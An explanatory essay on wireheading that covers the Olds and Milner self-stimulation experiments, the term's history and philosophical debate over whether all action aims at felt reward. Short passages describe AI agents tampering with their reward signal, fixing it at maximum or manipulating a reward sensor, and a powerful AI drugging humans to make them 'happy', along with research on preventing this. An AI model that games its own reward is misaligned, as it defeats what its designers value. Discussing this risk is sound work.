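# Wireheading and the Claim That All Human Action Is Wireheading

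## What does wireheading mean, and what is claimed about human action?

Wireheading means raising one's own reward signal or good feeling directly instead of achieving what normally produces it. The word first referred to a literal wire, an electrode that sends current into the brain circuits that food, drink and sex ordinarily act on. Writers now also use it for drugs and gambling, and for computer programs that tamper with the score their designers trained them to raise. Some people go much further and claim that ordinary human action, such as cooking a meal, is also wireheading, because people do such things for the good feeling that success brings.

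That last claim is about motives, so experiments with electrodes can't settle it. But it draws on the image of an animal that gives up everything for its own reward, which comes from a Montreal laboratory in the 1950s. The popular account of what happened there is partly wrong.

### The rats

In 1953, James Olds, a young psychologist from Harvard, went to McGill University to learn how to study the brain. Peter Milner, then a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. They wanted to stimulate the reticular system, a part of the midbrain that researchers associated with sleep, but the electrode in Olds's first rat missed the midbrain and ended up well forward of it, according to Norgren (2015) in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds let the rat wander on a table top and occasionally switched the current on by hand. The rat kept returning to the place where it had last received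 the current, and when Olds picked a new place, the rat's preference moved too. Nobody knows exactly where the electrode lay, because the rat died before the tests were finished and the two men could not recover its brain. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, an X-ray suggested that it was in or near the septal area, in the middle of the forebrain.

For the experiment published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) switched to a Skinner box, a cage with a lever. Pressing the lever sent a pulse of current into the rat's brain but delivered no food or water. The fifteen rats had electrodes in different places. Each day they had three hours with the current on and then half an hour with it off, and the experimenters counted the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat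 pressed the lever at least once.

SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school students, lists the results by site. The four rats with septal electrodes responded in 75 to 92% of the intervals while the current was on, and in 6 to 21% once it was off. A rat with an electrode in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, responded in 6% with the current on. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, never pressed the lever while the current was on but pressed it a little when the current was off, so they were probably avoiding the stimulation. Apart from those for the septal area, the results for each of these sites come from one or two animals. Olds and Milner were still impressed by the septal rats, and NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner,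 1954* quotes them as writing that "the control exercised over the animal's behavior by means of this reward is extreme".

A share of intervals doesn't show how fast a rat pressed, though, since a rat that presses once every half-minute and one that presses constantly can both score 100%. *James Olds*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences (Thompson, 1999), reprints Olds's description of the first rat in the box, which includes a rate. After two to five minutes of learning, the rat pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current half an hour later, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

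Later rats pressed faster, at rates that depended on where the electrode was placed. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported around 200 presses an hour for electrodes at the front of the forebrain, some 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and sex), and up to 7,000 at one site in the midbrain, or nearly two a second. When the pedal gave no stimulation, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. In an early survey by Olds and his colleagues, only 36 of the 76 electrodes made rats come back for more, while 11 made them stay away and 29 had no effect on motivation.

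To test whether the current was simply setting off a kind of fit that moved the paw up and down on the pedal, Olds ran rats through a maze with the pedal at the far end. They averaged more than 100 seconds on the first run of the first day and about 12 on the first run of the fourth day. They had not yet received any current that day, so a fit couldn't explain how they got through the maze so quickly. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and well-fed rats put up with far more pain for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

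The current also seems to have worked through circuits that serve ordinary needs, so it could produce the rewarding effect of eating without any food. At some sites, rats pressed faster when hungry. At others, castrated rats pressed faster after a testosterone injection, and sites that responded one way to hunger tended to respond the opposite way to the hormone. Olds took this as a sign that the reward systems for food and sex are partly separate.

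### Did the rats starve?

AISafety.info, a site that explains the risks of artificial intelligence to newcomers, gives the popular account, which traces the word wireheading to experiments in which some rats pressed a button until they died of hunger or thirst. Rats did starve in other experiments, but those in the 1954 experiment ate normally outside the box, and their sessions lasted a few hours.

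The closest example in the early work is a test that Olds described in 1956 and that Thompson reprints. Olds withheld food from a rat for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there, stopped at that point every time, and never went on to the food. This preference is startling in a hungry animal, but the test shows the rat skipping only one meal.

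Two years later Olds let rats press for 24 or 48 hours straight. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept going until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the septal area behaved differently. One pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or the whole day. So rats can apparently get enough stimulation of the septal area, the focus of the 1954 paper.

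The experiments in which rats starved had a different design. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, tested whether rats kept short of food would still press a bar for food when rewarding brain stimulation was also available. In experiments of this type, rats can get food and stimulation for only a limited time each day, so time spent at one lever leaves less for the other. Some rats spent that time on stimulation every day until they starved.

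*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) offers some evidence on how much of that was due to the current and how much to the time limit. Researchers continuously stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres through the hypothalamus where rats press a lever especially hard for stimulation, for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, levelled off within one to three weeks, and then gained weight with the current still running. The researchers concluded that they had refuted the old idea that this kind of stimulation overrides the need to eat. That seems too strong, because their rats received the current whatever they did and never had to choose between a lever and a meal. The result does suggest that the current doesn't abolish eating, and that the forced choice contributed a good deal to the deaths in the earlier studies.

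### The word

The word "wirehead" comes from fiction. In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) and related stories, a wirehead is a person with an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centres of the brain. Wireheads in these stories usually die because they stop looking after themselves. Niven explains the device by referring to rats that pressed a lever and ignored food until they died, which may be one reason so many people remember the experiment that way. By 1969, researchers had also stimulated the brains of human patients.

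Writers on artificial intelligence borrowed the word for a problem with machines. AISafety.info defines wireheading as the direct stimulation of an agent's reward mechanism, instead of the agent achieving its goals in the world. It gives the example of a counter inside the agent's head that registers how satisfied the agent is. Normally the counter goes up when things go well. If something turns it up directly, the agent is wireheaded. An artificial agent might do this to itself by gaining control of whatever sets its reward and fixing the reward at the maximum. Writers in this field also worry that an AI could wirehead people. A powerful system with the simple goal of making humans happy might pump them full of heroin.

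Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI research, uses the word even more broadly. It starts with electrodes, then extends the term to any method of maximising a good feeling that "fails to realize what we value", such as cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling. The entry quotes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to link the human case to the mechanical one. Omohundro describes pleasure as roughly what it is like to judge that things are going very well, but says that neurochemicals produce it, so anyone with access to them can produce pleasure when things are not going well at all.

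Counting cigarettes as wireheading extends the term beyond laboratory rats and science fiction characters to ordinary people. This raises the question of whether dinner parties count too.

### A dinner for friends

Suppose Anna spends the afternoon making a lamb stew for dinner with four friends. It comes out well, the friends stay late, and she goes to bed pleased. Nearly all of the dispute over wireheading is about how to describe her evening, and we need a few terms to do that.

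A *reward signal* is the quantity, in a brain or a machine, that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. If the evening goes well, a reward signal in Anna's brain makes her a little more likely to invite people again, and perhaps to brown the meat first next time. This learning can happen whether or not she notices anything.

*Felt reward* is the pleasure or relief that she experiences, such as the warmth when somebody asks for a second helping or the relief when the lamb isn't tough. Psychologists in the 1950s mostly equated reward with pleasure, as Norgren recalls, and Olds called his popular 1956 article "Pleasure centers in the brain". But in 1958 Olds explained reward only in terms of behaviour, saying that an animal repeats rewarded responses more often than chance would predict. Counts of lever presses measure this repetition, but not how the current felt to the rat. The Alignment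 Forum entry also allows that reward and pleasure may be distinct. Whether they go together is an empirical question, so it is safer to define them separately.

Anna wants to buy lamb only because she wants to make the stew, and she wants to make the stew because she wants her friends to eat well. Her desires for the lamb and the stew are *instrumental*, meaning that she wants these things as means to something else. An *ultimate* desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and a chain of instrumental desires ends with one. Anna's chain may end with her friends having a good evening, or it may go one step further, to her own pleasure in their having it. She would buy the same lamb in either case, so watching her cook won't show which desire is ultimate.

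The *object* of a desire is what would have to be true for the desire to be fulfilled, as opposed to how its fulfilment feels. If Anna wants her friends to eat well, the object is a fact about her friends. If her stew is dreadful but her friends praise it out of kindness, she feels pleasure even though her desire is unfulfilled. If she has to leave before the meal and never hears that her friends ate splendidly, her desire is fulfilled but she gets no pleasure from it. But if all she ultimately wants is the pleasure, her desire is fulfilled in the first case and not in the second.

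Suppose Anna has a button that produces the glow by itself. If she presses it and leaves the lamb in the shop, she is wireheading by any of the usual definitions, though those definitions disagree about harder cases.

### Three claims

The *universal claim* is that all human action is wireheading, because all of it aims at felt reward. On this view, Anna at the stove is doing the same thing as Anna with the button, but more slowly and with more effort.

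The weaker *degree claim* is that ordinary action and wireheading lie on one scale, with no sharp line between them. On this view, the dinner and the button differ in how much of the effort goes into producing the feeling rather than changing the world.

Weaker again is the *modest claim*, that some everyday behaviour is wireheading. Smoking and gambling are the standard examples.

People often offer evidence for the modest claim as though it supported the universal one. For example, a man who plays a slot machine until morning, knowing he isn't getting richer, seems to be there for the feeling, and people infer that everyone else acts for feelings too. But to extend that conclusion to Anna, somebody has to show that her dinner is the same sort of thing, and more examples of gamblers won't show that. The example may even count against the universal claim. In the expanded sense quoted above,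 gambling counts as wireheading because it fails to deliver what people value, and that complaint makes little sense unless people value something besides the feeling.

The degree claim doesn't prove the universal claim either. Anna's dinner could lie on the same scale as the button and still be very far from it, just as noon isn't dark even though there is no sharp line between night and day. Conversely, proving that Anna cooks for her friends' sake would refute the universal claim, but it wouldn't show that smoking isn't wireheading.

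## What is the argument that all human action is wireheading?

More stories about gamblers won't show that Anna's dinner is wireheading, so a defender of the universal claim needs an argument about action in general. It goes like this:

1. Whenever people act deliberately, they ultimately act for felt reward.
2. Outcomes in the world matter to them only as means to felt reward.
3. Acting for felt reward, with everything else as a means to it, is wireheading.
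4. So all deliberate action is wireheading, and an electrode is merely a more efficient means than the usual ones.

The word "deliberate" excludes sneezes and other reflexes. In *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021), the psychiatrist George Ainslie reserves the word for choices that a person could reject, and that standard works here too.

Premise 2 is needed in addition to premise 1 because people can want two things for their own sake at once. Anna might want the glow and also want her friends to eat well, with neither desire serving the other. She would then be acting for felt reward, as premise 1 requires, but also for something that no button could give her. Premise 2 rules this out. The argument needs all three premises, so it fails if any one of them is false.

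The remark about the electrode needs the extra assumption that the current feels good, and better than a dinner that takes the same effort. The rats' lever presses don't show that. But a defender can replace the electrode with an imaginary device that works perfectly, and the claim about Anna doesn't depend on what real electrodes do.

### Why felt reward might be behind every action

One reason to believe premise 1 comes from asking "why?" repeatedly. If someone asks Anna why she cares whether her friends have a good evening, she may well answer that it makes her happy, and if they ask why she wants to be happy, she'll probably have nothing to add. So every chain of instrumental desires seems to end in happiness.

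But people's reasons can also end with something other than happiness. Anna could have answered "because they're my friends" and had nothing to add. The questions show that she wants something for its own sake, but not what it is. Her remark about happiness might describe a welcome effect of the evening rather than her purpose in arranging it. Joseph Butler made a similar objection to hedonism in the eighteenth century, arguing that getting what they want pleases people because they already wanted the thing itself.

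A defender can also point to what people do when an activity doesn't produce the feeling they expected. Someone who takes up tennis and doesn't enjoy it usually stops. She decides that she was wrong about what she would enjoy, not that she valued tennis for its own sake all along. It seems natural to explain this by saying that she played for the feeling, and the same explanation covers much of ordinary life.

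Ainslie's work suggests another argument. People can choose between things that have little in common, such as taking a nap and doing a tax return, so some mechanism must be able to weigh any behaviour against any alternative. According to Ainslie, the options compete on the reward people expect from them. If every option competes on that one scale, then perhaps reward is what people are really after.

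That last step doesn't follow. A judge at a vegetable show gives points to marrows and onions to compare them, but she isn't trying to collect points. Ainslie also says that reward governs unconscious processes and operates during sleep, so what he calls reward is closer to what the previous section called a reward signal than to the felt reward in premise 1.

The same ambiguity comes up in current neuroscience. Rolls (2025) describes motivational states as states in which animals and people act to obtain anticipated rewards or avoid punishers, which sounds like premise 1. But the reward in his theory seems to be the thing the animal is working for, such as food, rather than a feeling, because emotional states arise when the animal gets or doesn't get the reward.

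### Bentham and Mill

Premise 1 is much older than experiments with brain electrodes. Philosophers call premises 1 and 2 together *psychological hedonism*. Schroeder (2014), in *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, defines it as the thesis that pleasure or the avoidance of pain is ultimately the only end anyone seeks, and that people seek everything else as a means to it.

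Its most famous statement is by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1780 that "Nature has placed mankind under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure." Bentham thought people governed this way could still care about others. His list of pleasures included those of benevolence, which people get from others' happiness, so he could have described Anna as a generous host who enjoys her friends' enjoyment.

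However, it isn't clear from Bentham's sentence how pleasure does its governing. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, finds two quite different theories in it:

- *Inferential hedonism* is the traditional view. People want things other than pleasure only because they believe that getting them will bring pleasure. Anna has worked out, perhaps without much thought, that a good dinner will make her feel good.
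- *Reinforcement hedonism* is a theory about why desires last. People can have ultimate desires for all sorts of things, including the welfare of others, but a desire persists only if it is in fact associated with pleasure. Anna may want her friends to eat well for their own sake. If neither the dinners nor the thought of them ever pleased her, she would eventually stop wanting it.

Garson allows for pleasure from imagining what we desire as well as from getting it. His example is a monk with a lifelong desire for sex that he never satisfies. The desire can last because the monk enjoys contemplating sex. Similarly, someone can want revenge and enjoy picturing it while knowing that taking it would probably be unpleasant.

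Both theories can explain why the tennis player quit. On the inferential theory, she played for enjoyment and gave up when she learned that there wouldn't be any. On the reinforcement theory, she may have wanted to play well for its own sake and lost that desire because no pleasure sustained it. So we can't tell which theory is right from the fact that people give up unrewarding activities, and only the inferential theory supports premise 1. Garson rejects inferential hedonism and defends reinforcement hedonism. He would say that pleasure governs Anna's behavior, but he wouldn't have to say that she cooks in order to get it.

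John Stuart Mill, who was brought up on Bentham's ideas, supports the argument less than his reputation suggests. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. This resembles premise 1, but Mill also thought that people can come to want money or virtue for its own sake. A miser first wants money for what it can buy, then comes to want the money itself. Mill explained that the money has become part of the miser's happiness and is no longer a means to it. This is hard to reconcile with premise 2, which implies that money could only be a means to a feeling.

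Mill also made an exception for settled purposes. He thought a person of firm character may carry out a plan without thinking of the pleasure in it, and may continue even after most of that pleasure has gone. If so, premise 1 is false of some deliberate actions. Mill ranked pleasures by kind as well as amount, so he could have denied that any current, however strong, was an efficient substitute for good conversation.

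### Morillo's reward event

Neuroscience later gave hedonists a physical candidate for what everybody wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke and many of his contemporaries seem to have thought of pleasure as a simple conscious event that one can distinguish from everything around it, and some of their modern counterparts regard it as some short-term activity of the brain.

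The American philosopher Carolyn Morillo built a theory of motivation on this idea. In "The Reward Event and Motivation" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1990), she argued that people intrinsically desire an event inside the brain. In her 1995 book, *Contingent Creatures*, she treats pleasure as a distinct quality of experience that involves no judgement and is separable from whatever causes it. She argues that pleasure is essential to all positive motivation. She also argues that it is the only intrinsic good in human life apart from moral goods. That last claim is about what is worth having, so someone could accept it and still believe that people often pursue other things.

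On this theory, roughly, when Anna's friends laugh and ask for more stew, their laughter sets off activity in her reward centres, and that activity is what she wants for its own sake. Her friends matter because her brain happens to respond to them, and a creature with a different brain might get the same activity from something else. The button would produce it without the friends. It's easy to see why the electrode experiments appealed to Morillo, who discusses them in the book along with addiction. If the current alone produces what food and company normally produce, this shared effect looks like a good candidate for what everyone wants.

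Of the published theories discussed here, hers comes closest to premises 1 and 2. She also presents hedonism as an empirical theory, so evidence could count against it. Neuroscientists have since found that wanting a reward and taking pleasure in it can occur separately, which directly challenges premise 1. Schroeder thinks these findings don't refute hedonism by themselves, but do when combined with some philosophical principles.

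Another problem doesn't depend on new experiments. Activity in the reward centres might lead to every action without being what the person wants. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder start from the same part of the brain as Morillo but reach the opposite view. A review of *In Praise of Desire* explains that, in their theory, to desire something is to have a reward system directed at it. If Anna's reward system is directed at her friends' eating well, then that is what she desires, and the activity in her brain is part of how she comes to desire it.

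Some theorists give pleasure a large role in motivation without making it the goal. The philosopher Leonard Katz, reviewing Schroeder's earlier book *Three Faces of Desire*, points out that the better hedonists, such as Moritz Schlick, explain action by the pleasure a person takes *now* in some future prospect, whether selfish or unselfish. On Schlick's view, Anna is moved by the pleasant thought of her friends at the table, not by a desire to feel pleased when they get there. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, goes further and builds pleasure into desire itself. When someone imagines an outcome, the brain's valuation networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that response becomes part of how the person represents the outcome. So pleasure could be present in all of Anna's desires even though most of them were about her friends.

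### Do outcomes matter only as means?

Suppose Anna protests that she really cares about her friends. A defender of premise 2 can reply that she is confusing her feelings about a predicted state of the world with caring about that state. She feels warm when she pictures the dinner going well and feels dread when she pictures it going badly, then picks the option that feels better. The defender can argue that caring about her friends directly would add nothing to this explanation. Her sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because people often act first and make up their reasons afterwards.

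Ainslie gives this view some theoretical support. He proposes that people generate much of their reward internally, through memory, fantasy and thinking about the future, since these activities must be rewarding to compete for attention. People usually attach the reward to some outside event, but in his view this doesn't mean the event is rewarding in itself. A defender could say that Anna still cooks, even though she can produce reward by daydreaming, because daydreams soon become stale and real friends, whose actions she can't control, keep the reward fresh.

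The weak point is the step from how Anna evaluates outcomes to what she values. A simple calculation from *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, an essay about the design of artificial agents, helps to show why. Imagine a program with two options, and write *u* for how good the result of an option is by the program's own standard. Option A leads to a poor result and also fools the program into registering an excellent one. Option B leads to a fairly good result, which the program registers correctly. With made-up numbers:

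| | Actual value of the result | Value the program will register |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | *u* = 2 | *u* = 10 |
| Option B | *u* = 6 | *u* = 6 |

If the program chooses whichever option will make it register the highest number, it picks A, because 10 is more than 6. A program could instead predict the state of the world under each option and score that prediction by its present standard. This program picks B, because the predicted result of A scores only 2 by that standard, even though the program also predicts that A will make it register 10.

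Both programs have to compute an internal number to choose, but only the one that picks A has a high number as its goal. Similarly, Anna may have to consult her feelings to compare two evenings even if she isn't trying to improve those feelings. This answers the defender's question, because caring about the friends directly would show in what Anna does when she can foresee that her feelings won't match the facts.

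This shows that premise 2 isn't true of every possible agent, but humans may still resemble the program that picks A. Defenders often say they do, because human brains learn by reinforcement. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, warn that artificial agents trained this way have an incentive to manipulate the reward sensor. But they also propose an agent that uses the reward signal to learn what is valuable, with a constraint on its actions that removes this incentive. Tomasik (2014) suggests, more speculatively, that some agents may be smart enough to see that wireheading would leave their current goals less satisfied. So even if people learn from reward, they may not come to seek it.

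Defenders also say that premise 2 is simpler, because if felt reward explains everything, there is no need to add a second kind of motive. Arguments from simplicity are often good, but Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, whose work Garson discusses, give a reason to doubt this one. A parent who cares about her child for its own sake needs one desire. A hedonist parent needs a desire for pleasure, a belief that looking after the child will bring it, and a further desire that depends on that belief, so she stops caring for the child if the belief fails. Sober and Wilson conclude that evolution was more likely to produce the first kind of parent. Garson finds their argument strong but not decisive, and it makes it hard to treat hedonism as the default that everyone else must disprove.

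Premise 2 oddly implies that Anna should fake her dinner if she can do so reliably, because it is rational to choose the easier of two means to the same end. The futurist Greg Stock seems to have reasoned this way. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls Stock's prediction that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace actual discovery because they would be so much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them, which seemed to surprise Stock.

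Yudkowsky's refusal is evidence against premise 2, since he expected the pill to feel better and still didn't want it. It isn't proof, because he might have refused because he found the thought of taking the pill unpleasant. Philosophers have put the same choice to many people using an imaginary experience machine, and the refusals of those who declined are also evidence against premise 2, but not proof.

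### From felt reward to wireheading

Suppose that premises 1 and 2 are true, and Anna really does cook only for the glow. Is she wireheading?

The argument that all human action is wireheading holds that the method shouldn't matter if the end is the same. A writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, notes that people already use many chemicals and activities to make themselves happy, and asks why an electrical jolt would be "unnatural" if chocolate and exercise are natural. Olds's experiments support this comparison somewhat, because his current seems to have worked through circuits that also serve hunger and sex, which would mean that chocolate and electrodes act on the same system.

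But the usual definitions of wireheading require more than pursuing a feeling. AISafety.info, for example, contrasts stimulating the reward mechanism directly with achieving one's goals in the world. Anna gets her glow by feeding people, so her dinner isn't wireheading by that definition. A hedonist can therefore accept premises 1 and 2 and deny premise 3. She can say that everyone seeks pleasure but only some people wirehead to get it, just as people who want money don't all print it. This leaves open how direct the route to the feeling must be to count as wireheading.

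The broader definition in the wiki entry on wireheading requires a failure to realise what people value. If felt reward is the only thing anyone values for its own sake, a person who presses the button gets exactly what she values. Under this definition, premises 1 and 2 would make it impossible to wirehead by producing a good feeling that is real, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that all human action is wireheading.

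A defender can avoid this by defining wireheading more broadly, as any pursuit of felt reward for its own sake. The argument then works, but "all human action is wireheading" means no more than "psychological hedonism is true". The claim no longer implies that Anna is cheating or missing out on something, and that implication is what made it sound alarming.

This may be why so few people assert the full argument. Bentham comes close to premises 1 and 2 on the traditional reading, and Morillo comes closer, but neither theory requires premise 3. Garson and Schlick each hold that pleasure plays a part in all motivation, without claiming that every action aims at one's own future pleasure. Some participants in online discussions of AI do defend premises 1 and 2 much as given here, citing heroin and video games as signs that people want to wirehead. But even they tend to argue that people have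 no good reason to refuse the button, rather than that everything people do is already wireheading.

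## If getting what we want feels good, do we want it for the feeling?

Anna goes to bed pleased after her dinner, and a defender of premise 1 infers that this pleasure was the purpose of the dinner. Most successes feel good, so the same inference would apply to much of what people do.

The inference is bad, as the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) explains in *Psychological Egoism* with an example from William James. An ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage. Pleasure could likewise accompany every success without ever being the aim.

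Feinberg also doubts that pleasure accompanies success so regularly. People often get exactly what they wanted and feel little, or feel let down. This is easy to miss because "satisfaction" can mean either the fulfilment of a desire or the pleasure that may follow.

Hedonism could still be true for some other reason. But Joseph Butler thought he could disprove it from the fact that success feels good.

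### Butler's stone

In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), Butler, an Anglican clergyman who later became a bishop, argues that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure depends on the appetite, and the appetite is for food, not for pleasure. Someone who wanted only pleasure would therefore enjoy nothing, because they would have no appetite for anything that could give them pleasure.

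Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln, which may not be true. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow squealing because her piglets were drowning in a slough. He stopped the coach and pulled the piglets out, then insisted that he had done it for his own peace of mind, since thinking of the sow would have bothered him all day. Feinberg replies that if Lincoln hadn't cared about the pigs, leaving them wouldn't have bothered him and saving them wouldn't have pleased him. So the pleasure Lincoln cites as proof of his selfishness is evidence that he wanted something other than his own pleasure.

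Feinberg then imagines a man called Jones, who has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport, work or other people, and wants only to be happy. Feinberg thinks Jones is bound to fail, because happiness comes from pursuing other things for their own sake. This is the *paradox of hedonism*. If it holds, every happy person is a counterexample to premise 1.

Spiteful people can be counterexamples too. Butler noticed that people will ruin themselves to hurt an enemy, and he wished they were more selfish. A man who spends his savings suing his neighbour may want the neighbour to be miserable, which is as much a fact about somebody else as Anna's friends eating well.

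### What Sober and Wilson reply

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson reject hedonism, but in *Unto Others* (1998) they argue that Butler didn't refute it. Suppose Butler is right that Anna is pleased because she wanted her friends to eat well and they did. That explains her pleasure, but not why she had the desire. She may have wanted them to eat well only because she wanted pleasure and believed that a good dinner would bring it. Her desire would then be instrumental, but satisfying it could still please her, just as people are delighted to find a parking space even though nobody wants one for its own sake.

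A hedonist can explain Lincoln's distress in a similar way. A smoke alarm is unpleasant even to someone with no prior desire about smoke alarms, and perhaps the squealing of animals is too. Lincoln would then be saving the piglets to end his own distress. Feinberg leaves room for this explanation because he distinguishes pleasant sensations, such as the warmth of a bath, from the satisfaction of getting what one wants, and only satisfaction depends on an earlier desire. If Anna's glow is more like the warmth of a bath, feeling it doesn't prove that she wanted anything besides the glow.

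The same distinction limits the paradox of hedonism. Jones could enjoy a good massage, and a button that produced pleasure directly would suit him perfectly. At most, Feinberg shows that people who want only happiness will struggle to get it in the ordinary ways.

His last argument is that hedonism leads to an infinite regress if "pleasure" means satisfaction. If people desire only satisfaction, the desire being satisfied can only be a desire for satisfaction, and so on forever. But hedonists accept that people have other desires and say that these are instrumental, so Anna's satisfaction can be the satisfaction of her desire to feed her friends.

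Still, I think part of Butler's argument remains a difficulty for hedonists. If the only pleasure in feeding friends came from satisfying a desire to feed them, a hedonist would have no reason to acquire that desire.

Someone who wants a thing only for the pleasure it brings must expect some pleasure that doesn't depend on already wanting it. That is plausible for sugar and warm baths, but less so for the proof of a theorem or a friend's exam results, which seem to please only people who care about them. A hedonist can say that people learned to enjoy such things by associating them with simpler pleasures, but this needs evidence in each case. Butler's argument therefore works better as a challenge to explain why people enjoy the things they enjoy than as a proof that hedonism is false.

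### Pleasant thoughts and thoughts of pleasure

Suppose Tom, who has two small children, buys a life insurance policy that pays out only if he dies. He will never enjoy the money, so what feeling could he be buying the policy for?

The obvious answer is peace of mind, which he gets as soon as he signs. But Schlick's view, that Anna is moved to cook by the pleasant thought of her friends at the table, allows another answer. In *Problems of Ethics* (1930), Schlick, the German philosopher at the centre of the Vienna Circle, distinguished finding a thought pleasant from thinking of a future pleasure. When Tom pictures his children staying in their home after his death, he finds the thought comforting, or at least much better than the thought of them having to leave. But he isn't picturing himself feeling comforted, or picturing himself at all.

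So a feeling Tom has now may move him to sign, even though what he wants is his children's security. If all choices are like this, premise 1 is false.

Peace of mind may be part of Tom's motive too. To test whether it is his only motive, suppose he learns that his insurer will probably go bankrupt in thirty years, and he knows that he'll have forgotten this by next month. Switching to another company would take days of paperwork. If he wants only peace of mind, he could easily be better off putting up with a few weeks of mild worry. If he switches anyway, a hedonist can say that he couldn't stand even those few weeks. But Schlick would also expect the worry to move him, so we can't tell from Tom's worry whether he switches to stop worrying or to protect his children.

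### Could anything count against hedonism?

Critics complain that the hedonist's theory is unfalsifiable because it can account for any action. Feinberg mentions Christian martyrs who went to the lions, and Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves on fire and threw themselves at German tanks. A hedonist can say that the martyrs expected heaven and that the soldiers couldn't have lived with the shame of holding back. But if a soldier had run away instead, the hedonist would have said that he was avoiding pain. The theory fits both outcomes equally well, so it doesn't explain either.

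Feinberg doesn't bring this charge against every version of hedonism. He thinks the theory that people seek only pleasant sensations is testable and plainly false. He also accepts that a cynic who points to self-deception makes no logical mistake. People do often hide selfish motives from themselves, but the cynic doesn't have the evidence to show that they always do.

Hedonists can reply that a general theory like theirs is tested through its specific versions. For example, "He did it to avoid shame" implies that he wouldn't have done it if he had expected to feel no shame, which could turn out to be false. They can add that people who believe some ultimate desires aren't for pleasure can also respond to each failed example by suggesting another, so if this makes hedonism untestable, it makes the denial of hedonism untestable too.

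This defence is reasonable, but hedonists who use it must give up the specific versions of hedonism that fail. The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing such versions one at a time.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) sets out the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, that feeling empathy for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. Its most popular rival is the explanation Lincoln gave for his own behavior, which psychologists call *aversive-arousal reduction*. It holds that seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and that people help in order to stop feeling bad.

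The two theories predict different behavior when people can easily leave. Someone who only wants to stop feeling bad can walk away, but that doesn't help the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how Batson and his colleagues used this difference in an experiment published in 1981. Students watched a recording of an actor, which they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she worked on a task. After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching whether she would take Elaine's place.

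The researchers varied two things. To raise or lower empathy, they gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, which showed values and interests either very like the student's own or very different. To vary the ease of escape, they told some students that they could go if they refused, and told others that they would have to watch eight more trials. The percentages who agreed to take the shocks were:

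| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Must keep watching | 64% | 82% |

The students with low empathy behaved as the rival theory predicts, and mostly helped only when they would otherwise have had to keep watching. But ten of those with high empathy (91%) helped even when they could simply leave. Each group had only eleven students. Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments with a different person in need and a different way of making it easy or hard to leave.

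When they described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", however, even students who reported a good deal of empathy tended to help only when escape was hard. Batson had expected this, since people can want to help but want even more to avoid pain. That is sensible, but it also shows that his hypothesis, much like hedonism, can accommodate both helping and not helping.

A more serious problem is that leaving the room may not end the distress. If you left your mother in serious trouble, you would probably go on thinking about her. Students who felt empathy for Elaine may have expected to go on thinking about her too. If so, helping was their only way to feel better, and both theories predict that they would help. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,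 people who felt more empathy were still more likely to help when they expected to forget the victim fairly easily, which is evidence against Lincoln's theory, at least in situations like these.

### Other selfish reasons to help

Batson and other psychologists have tested several more explanations in a similar way. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, they vary whether helping is the most effective way to reach the selfish goal in question, then see whether people who feel empathy still help.

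People may help others because they fear what others will think of them. To test this, researchers showed students notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student, and then gave them an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some students believed that nobody would know if they declined, while others believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know. In both groups, students who had tried to imagine how Janet felt offered her more time than those who had read the notes objectively.

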